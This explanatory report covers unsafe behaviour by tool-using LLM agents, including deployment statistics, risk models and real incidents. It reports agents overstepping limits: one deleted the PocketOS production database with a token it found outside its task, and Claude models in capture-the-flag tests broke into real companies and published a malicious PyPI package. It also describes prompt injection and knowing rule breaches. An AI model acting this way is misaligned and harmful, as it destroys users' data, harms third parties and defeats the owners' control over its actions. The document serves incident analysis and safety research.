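# Unsafe behaviour of language-model agents that use tools and act in the physical world

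## What is an LLM agent, and when is its behaviour unsafe?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. An LLM agent consists of such a model and a second program that runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the second program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model chooses again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists research, software engineering, customer service and the control of robots among the uses of agents.

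A chatbot can write something harmful, but a filter may catch it before anyone reads it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter cannot restore a file that an agent has deleted or recall an email that it has sent. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a language model on its own, which affects the world only through its text, from an agent, which changes its surroundings directly and may have access to computers, data and money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

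### From text to action

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the response is complete. Because of this sampling, the same input can produce different outputs, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, explains. One safe run by an agent is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be safe.

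The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the stored numbers that set how strongly each node in a large network influences the others. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In fine-tuning, developers train the finished model further on a narrower set of data, such as X-ray images and reports. This adjusts the same weights that the rest of the model's behaviour depends on, so it can also change other behaviour unintentionally.

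Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they have people rate its outputs and reward the kind that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the tokens that begin a refusal far more probable when a harmful request comes in. The model generates a refusal like any other output, based on its weights and the text in its context, and the training adds no separate rule that inspects requests.

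Many operators also quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for instance, cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter and makes the model cheaper to run. Quantization changes each weight slightly by rounding it to the nearest value the shorter format can hold, and the model's refusals also depend on these rounded weights.

A language model needs tools to delete a file. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer sends the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the arguments. The developer's program, not the model, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.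 This loop usually ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. The model has no other view of the task or the machine it is working on.

### An agent frees disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space on an office server with a 500-gigabyte disk. The agent has one tool, which runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Every step in this invented example is ordinary.

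The model first requests a report on disk usage, and the program returns a figure of 96%. A second request lists the largest items: 14 gigabytes of downloaded software packages, 6 gigabytes of logs, and a 210-gigabyte folder named exports_old. The third request deletes the downloaded packages. This is harmless because the server can download them again, but the disk is still 93% full.

Before its next request, the model writes in its reasoning that exports_old is an outdated copy of the current exports folder, so removing it is safe. Nothing in the context supports this, since the listing gave only a name and a size. The folder holds the only copy of three years of records, and a colleague renamed it in the spring when the team started a new one. But the model's claim is now part of the context, which every later token depends on, and a delete command has become a likely continuation. The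 model outputs the command and the program runs it. A last check shows the disk is 51% full, and the model reports that the job is done.

The agent went straight from the wrong belief (shorthand for a statement that the model's output treats as true) to deleting the files, and nothing in the loop tested the belief first. One more harmless command, to compare the two folders, would have exposed the error. Safety training didn't help, because the user asked for nothing harmful and there was nothing to refuse. The final check couldn't catch the error either, because the amount of free space is the same whether the deleted files were rubbish or records.

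*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, catalogued small changes to the wording of harmless instructions that led agents to act harmfully. In 31 cases (35.6%), wording such as "clean up" or "optimize storage" led agents to delete or overwrite original files. This percentage is a share of the triggers catalogued, not the rate at which agents destroy something when asked to tidy up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a user's complaint that a coding agent deleted years of teaching materials while reorganising folders.

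### What a reset does not undo

The example can be described formally. *AutoSpec* (2026) defines an action as a pair consisting of a tool and its arguments. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent and its environment as one system that moves between states. Action a₁ takes the system from a starting state v₀ to v₁, action a₂ takes it to v₂, and so on. Each move is a transition, and the whole sequence is the agent's trajectory. The probability of each possible next action depends on everything that has happened so far.

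*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits the state into two parts. The epistemic state E is the agent's context and the information it has gathered. The world state W is whatever its actions have changed in the outside world. After n steps the pair is (Eₙ, Wₙ). If a user notices the missing records and clears the conversation, only E is reset. The pair is then (E₀, Wₙ), so the context no longer mentions the deletion but the records are still missing.

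A reset can even add to the damage, because a restarted agent with no record of its earlier actions may repeat them, for example by making the same payment twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, names such duplicates as a typical failure and found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Context is also harder to erase than the formal description assumes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which intermediate results from an abandoned line of work stayed on the server that ran the model and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

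How much of W anyone can restore depends on the action. Zhai and colleagues distinguish four classes.

| Class | Can anyone undo the effect? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | There is nothing to undo, since the action leaves the world as it was | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly, with an inverse action | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | No, but a further action brings about an acceptable result | Sending a correction after an email, cancelling a booking for a fee |
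| Irreversible | No, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup |

They then prove that once a compensable or irreversible action conflicts with what the user wants, no planner or better model can avoid the cost. The proof is a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, someone has to change the tools to lower the cost, for example by making deletion reversible by default.

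Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of its available tools that belong to the first two classes. They infer that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent calls the remaining tools at least as often as their share of the available tools, which an agent that spends most of its steps reading files does not do.

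The class of an action depends on the situation as well as the command. Deleting exports_old would have been reversible with a good backup. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the prior state, the agent or whoever does the restoring must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The last condition means a backup cannot undo a disclosure, since people who read a public post still know what it said after it is deleted. Restoring can also do harm. In the paper's experiments, when somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work.

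Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that 20 existing servers offer to agents. They put 333 in the lowest of their five classes, where recovery is not a concern, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest. The labels are drafts, and the counts don't measure what agents do with the tools. When one of the two reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Careful readings of the same tool can evidently differ on whether its effects are recoverable, and an agent in the middle of a task usually has less information than a reviewer.

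### Four sources of unsafe action

An action is unsafe if it causes or risks serious harm, or if it exceeds what the user or owner authorised. For example, an agent that finishes a report by reading a colleague's private mail without permission acts unsafely, even if it harms nobody.

Harm can also build up over several steps that each look innocent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither lighting the stove nor fetching the parcel breaks this rule by itself, but the robot breaks it if it stays away too long. They therefore define a system as safe if it never reaches a state that an expert has labelled unsafe. This definition works well for the stove but is harder to apply to authorisation, because two runs can leave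 identical files on a disk when the user approved the deletion in only one of them. To distinguish the two runs, the state would have to record who permitted what.

The deletion of exports_old could have come about in four ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The user may have wanted the harm, as when a departing employee asks the agent to destroy the team's records and the agent complies. Harmful requests like this are the case that refusal training addresses most directly.

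A third party can also misuse an agent whose user means no harm. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives both the user's instructions and the material as tokens in one context. For example, an attacker could add a line to a text file on the server instructing any clean-up agent to remove exports_old first.

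In the story above, the unsafe behaviour came from a mistake about the situation. The goal was harmless, but the agent made an error when turning it into a concrete command. Li and colleagues describe wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common form. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy.

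In a variant of this example, the developer's instructions forbid deleting any records without asking. The model repeats the rule in its reasoning, notes that the disk is still 93% full, and issues the delete command anyway. This is a knowing breach of limits in pursuit of the task. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead. The evidence that a breach was knowing is often what the model writes about its own action. If it writes nothing, an observer may be unable to tell a knowing breach from a mistake.

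Anthropic categorises unsafe behaviour differently. It leaves out harmful requests, presumably because it is concerned with protecting the user, and includes "overeager behavior", in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password or access key it happened to find. Many such cases fall between a mistake and a knowing breach, since nobody had written the limit down. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not see this in practice. A knowing breach, as defined above, does not require such a goal, since the agent is still doing the user's task, but by means the user ruled out.

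### Embodied agents and decision support

The agent on the office server acts only on software. An embodied agent, like the one in the kitchen, moves a robot or operates a physical device. Some embodied agents run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and written instructions and returns motor commands. An embodied agent follows the same loop as a software agent, with sensor readings in place of command output, but its world state includes people and hot stoves and keeps changing while the model computes.

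In decision support, the model recommends or assesses and a person makes the final choice. If the server's administrator had only asked a chatbot what to delete, the chatbot would have made the same false claim about exports_old, but the records would have survived unless the administrator typed the command. The outcome then depends on whether that person checks the claim. The check can fail because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny. An agent that needs a person's approval before each command falls between decision support and an agent that acts on its own, because the program executes the action but only after someone has agreed to it.

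## How widely are agents deployed, and how does scale change the risk?

There is no public count of the agents in use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, reports that it was unclear even who develops the most influential agents or in which fields people deploy them. The available evidence is mostly companies' figures for their own users and a few studies of logged activity.

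### How many people use agents

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Active use is lower. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that just over 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week, based on internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch. According to Sizov's *Muse AI already has more than 10 million users* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people.

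Coding agents have grown faster. Dong (2026) reports in *Up 2.5-fold in a week, sevenfold in five months* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million in early June. Huxiu (2026) puts the figure at 20 million by late August in *OpenAI Codex passes 20 million active users*. But the later counts seem to cover more than the early ones. In July OpenAI was counting Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. Zimubang (2026) also notes in *A million new users a day* that OpenAI did not define an active user. The twentyfold rise is therefore at best a rough estimate of Codex's growth.

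User counts also don't measure how much work each person delegates. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run several agent sessions at once. The number of running agents can therefore grow faster than the number of users.

### How long agents work without a person

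The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete 50% of the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

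METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates of the length of tasks models can finish were unreliable above 16 hours, because the test set held too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

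The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

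METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, since they are self-contained and a program can score most of them. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam (2026) uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that estimates of the task length agents can handle at 80% success, when based on METR's chart, are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability score rather than taken from METR's measurements of the same models, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the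 gap itself is hard to dismiss.

People let agents run for much shorter periods than these horizons might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. These figures are almost a year old.

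### What agents may do, and who approves it

Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but stepping in works only if the damage is slow enough to stop or can be reversed.

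Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the trajectory, so "involved in some way" may mean much less than approval.

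Software engineering made up nearly half of these calls, and no other field exceeded a few per cent. Sizov reports that people connect Muse, a personal agent, to their email and calendars, and that it makes purchases through a link to their bank accounts. Among engaged users who bought things this way, over a quarter spent more than $200 per purchase on average. The AI Agent Index places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 of its five-level autonomy scale, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5, where a person has little opportunity to intervene during the task.

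Much less evidence has been measured about agents that control physical devices. Anthropic's sample included groups of tool calls for moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and for responding to fires, but the company could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated. Robot sales cannot be used to estimate how many such agents are deployed, because most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and involve no language model.

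### From rates to incidents

If agents take N actions and a share r of those actions is unsafe, the expected number of incidents is N × r. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million agents each take 100 actions a day and one action in a million is unsafe. That gives a billion actions and 1,000 expected incidents a day. A developer who tested the same agent on 10,000 actions would have a 99% chance of seeing no incidents.

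More deployment raises N. Wider permissions can make each incident worse, and they can also raise r, because a mistaken command that the system would once have blocked now goes through.

Long tasks bring a related problem. If each step is unsafe with probability p, it is safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent steps are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one unsafe step is therefore

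1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action (an illustrative figure), a 500-step task has about a 39% chance of at least one. Cutting the chance per step to 0.01% lowers the risk per task to 5%, but it returns to 39% if the task takes 5,000 steps. To keep the risk per task constant, the chance per step has to fall as fast as the number of steps grows. If the number of steps doubled every 3.6 months, in line with METR's trend, the chance per step would have to fall about tenfold each year. The number of steps may well grow more slowly, since METR notes that agents often need fewer actions than people do.

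A long time horizon also says little about high reliability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the task length at which a model succeeds with probability q as

h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an illustrative h of 40 hours and a β of 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks to just over a minute. The safe length of an unsupervised task may therefore be far shorter than the 50% horizon, though these are not safety figures, because most failed tasks do no harm.

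### When failures are not independent

The formula for long tasks assumes that p is the same at every step and that the outcome of one step does not affect the next. The second assumption did not hold for the agent on the office server, because its false claim about exports_old stayed in the context and made the delete command more likely.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula overestimate the risk. Suppose an agent is unsafe at every step of one task in 1,000 and safe in all the others. Its average rate per step is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of its 500-step tasks contain an unsafe action, rather than the 39% given by the formula.

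There is good evidence that success and failure cluster in this way. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of the same task would have given identical results only about 3% of the time, so the task itself largely determined the result.

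Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, even when they run in different places. They have identical weights, so similar inputs give similar probabilities for the next token. Many also share the developer's instructions, receive the same update on the same day and read the same web pages. A phrase that leads one copy to delete original files will probably lead copies in other offices to do the same, and a second copy that checks the first may accept the mistake.

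Correlation between failures leaves the expected number of incidents unchanged but makes bad days much worse. If 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one fails per day. If they fail independently, a day with even ten failures is extremely rare. If they always fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000, on average, and none fail on the other 999.

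Between these extremes, the variance in the number of failures among N copies is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c]

where c is the correlation between any two copies. With 10 million copies and the same p, the expected number is 10,000 a day. The standard deviation is about 100 if c is zero. A correlation of just 0.001 raises it to about 10,000, as large as the average itself. Backups and support staff that could cope with a steady 10,000 failures might be overwhelmed by several times that number at once. Shared weights have one advantage here, which is that a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy with one update.

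### Forecasting rare failures

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a failure that occurs once in a million actions. If an agent completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million such tests. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting a 99% time horizon, which would require many more tasks than METR has.

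In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific output from the model's token probabilities, even if that output never appears in testing. The highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows. The method extends this trend to larger sets using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods.

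Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-16,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability is then 30% closer to zero. If it moves closer by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce the output about once in 110 attempts. Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

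The forecast depends on the test queries resembling real use. New tools, a new model version or an attacker who picks the worst input can invalidate it. Forecasting is also harder for agents than for chatbots, since estimating the probability of a disaster at step 400 may mean running the whole task many times.

### Does more use have to mean more harm?

Total expected harm is N × r × s, where N is the number of uses, r is the rate of incidents per use, and s is the average severity of an incident. If use grows twentyfold, total harm still falls if r × s falls by more than 95%. For example, cutting both the rate and the severity to a fifth of their former levels would still reduce total harm by 20%.

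Agents are becoming more competent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks imply that the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% between March and October 2026. That is a relative reduction of about 30%, far less than the growth in Codex users over a similar period. But neither company was measuring unsafe actions, and an agent can finish more tasks by exceeding its permissions more often.

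Incidents could become more or less severe overall, because tools that make deletion reversible reduce severity while the spread of agents from coding into banking and medicine increases it. Some of the harm agents cause also replaces harm that people would have caused, such as an office worker deleting the wrong folder. If agents make that mistake less often than the people they replace, incidents involving agents can rise while the total number of lost folders falls.

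## What have agents done wrong on real systems?

In April 2026, an agent similar to the one on the office server deleted a company's live database. The case is unusually well documented because the company that lost the data and the company that stored it both published accounts of the incident.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system that customers never see.

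The agent ran into a credential mismatch (login details that did not agree) and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the live production database, and the backups attached to it, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

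When Crane asked for a reason, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The quoted rule doesn't explicitly mention cloud storage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a confession is text generated from patterns in the training data and the conversation, and does not show that the agent understood the consequences. The request to Railway is on record, but the model generated the explanation afterwards, when the user asked for one, so the explanation is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted.

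On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, as the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The data was recoverable only because of these copies, which Crane did not know he could count on, and the recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

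### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In the summer of 2025, the coding service Replit deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission, as McLaughlin reports in *Rubrik Tests 'Undo Button' for Malfunctioning AI Agents*.

The loss at DataTalks.Club, a site that runs data courses, involved more steps and more human decisions. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, published a post-mortem as alexeyondata, titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has built. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates.

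Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice that the agent then unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent had some trouble deleting the duplicates individually, so it wrote that it would run Terraform's destroy command instead because this was cleaner and simpler. The command removes everything listed in the state file, so it deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and every automatic snapshot of it. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

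The destroy command looked reasonable to Grigorev too, and he let it run. A person who watches each step can make the same mistake as the agent, especially if the agent has just given a plausible reason for that step.

### Was it the model or the permissions?

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault, since he had handed over commands he should have reviewed and had never fully tested his backups. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Crane, by contrast, blamed the PocketOS deletion on Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and left the model's own responsibility for a later article.

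Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that a token could be limited to a single project or even a single environment, but conceded that the website did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes creating a project token and finding no warning about its powers and no option to limit them. The tokens Abdelwahab listed are also limited mostly by where they work rather than by which operations they allow. Crane could therefore have confined the token to one environment, if he had known how, but apparently not to managing domains.

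The immediate deletion was also a known feature. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while deletion through the website's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS case became public.

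Much of this dispute is about blame rather than facts. The PocketOS loss happened because the agent chose to delete the data, it had access to a token, the system accepted that token, and the backups disappeared along with the original. Changing any one of these would have prevented the damage or made it much smaller, so both sides are right that the cause they point to was necessary for the loss as it happened.

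The two sides disagree about what to change. There is good reason to work on models, since the token had done no harm until an agent used it for something nobody had requested, and a model that stops to ask in such situations is safer on every platform, including badly designed ones. But a model used billions of times will sometimes guess wrong, and a delay on deletion protects against every model and every careless employee. Permissions are the better place to start for a company deciding what to fix this week, because it controls them and can check that the fix works.

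How a company assigns blame also affects what outsiders can learn. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that internal Amazon documents originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and that somebody removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. It also blamed user error for a December outage that followed changes by its coding tool Kiro. That may be accurate if an engineer gave the tool too much access, but anyone who counts incidents by their official cause will miss the agent's part in this one.

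### Four break-ins during tests

Claude models have also broken into outside organisations' computers while Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic first described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It found a fourth in August and published a much longer assessment in September.

All four cases arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret text, the flag. Irregular, an outside partner company, built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic puts on its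 released products.

During an exercise in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail, and seven more attempts to give up also failed. The model then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, treated it as part of the exercise, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

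Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag either. It widened its search and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, the model described the site as real, but it still attacked the site, downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same thing happened in four separate runs, all against the same company, which illustrates how copies of one model make the same mistakes.

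An internal research model lost its target when the test system shut the target machine down on schedule after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then broke into a neighbouring company's system. Later it recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that staff at its fictional target regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. When the site's defences against automated registration hindered it, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and that an upload to the real PyPI would not be okay. One action later it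 concluded that it was probably in a simulation. After more than a thousand further actions, most of them attempts to obtain an account, it published the package.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. The harm could have been far worse if PyPI had acted more slowly or if ordinary users had installed the package.

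### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). The models had been told they were offline, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as simulated. It also noted with some optimism that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

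By September the company judged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. The misconfiguration remains the immediate cause, since none of the attacks could have reached anyone without it.

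To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies rated 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs at only three points, about 1% of its actions. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but the context changed how it interpreted the results.

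The more telling experiments used resampling, which meant cutting the record of an incident at a chosen point, editing the text the model had seen, and running the model from there many times. If belief in a simulation had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, Anthropic added signs that the situation was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at around 45%.

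This result is strong evidence against the July explanation, but it leaves at least two alternatives. The stated belief may have been a justification with little influence on the action. Or the model may have stopped only when it was nearly certain that the situation was real. Another result fits this second reading. When Anthropic inserted a line stating flatly that the machine was on the public internet, the model never continued along the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean continuing an attack that may well be hitting real people and stopping only when certain.

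A reminder of the rules became less effective as the model continued to act after receiving it. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a message limiting the exercise to the named systems was the last thing in the context. It stopped in 55% of runs when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. The model's own recent actions seem to have influenced it more than an explicit instruction did.

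Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to the plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% against 13%). Tools that translate the model's internal activity into text sometimes indicated doubts that were missing from its written reasoning, but their output can be fabricated, and Anthropic treats it as weak evidence.

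The other models responded to different cues. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-established business had no effect on Opus 4.7, which already treated its target as real. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the model's rate of engaging the target from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it read from the system without changing anything. A direct prohibition in the instructions cut the rate to zero. The model's error was mainly about permission. It assumed that any system it could reach was part of the exercise, and in replays of key moments it questioned this in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

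The research model's decision to stop was largely luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. The July account had described the model's one decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models.

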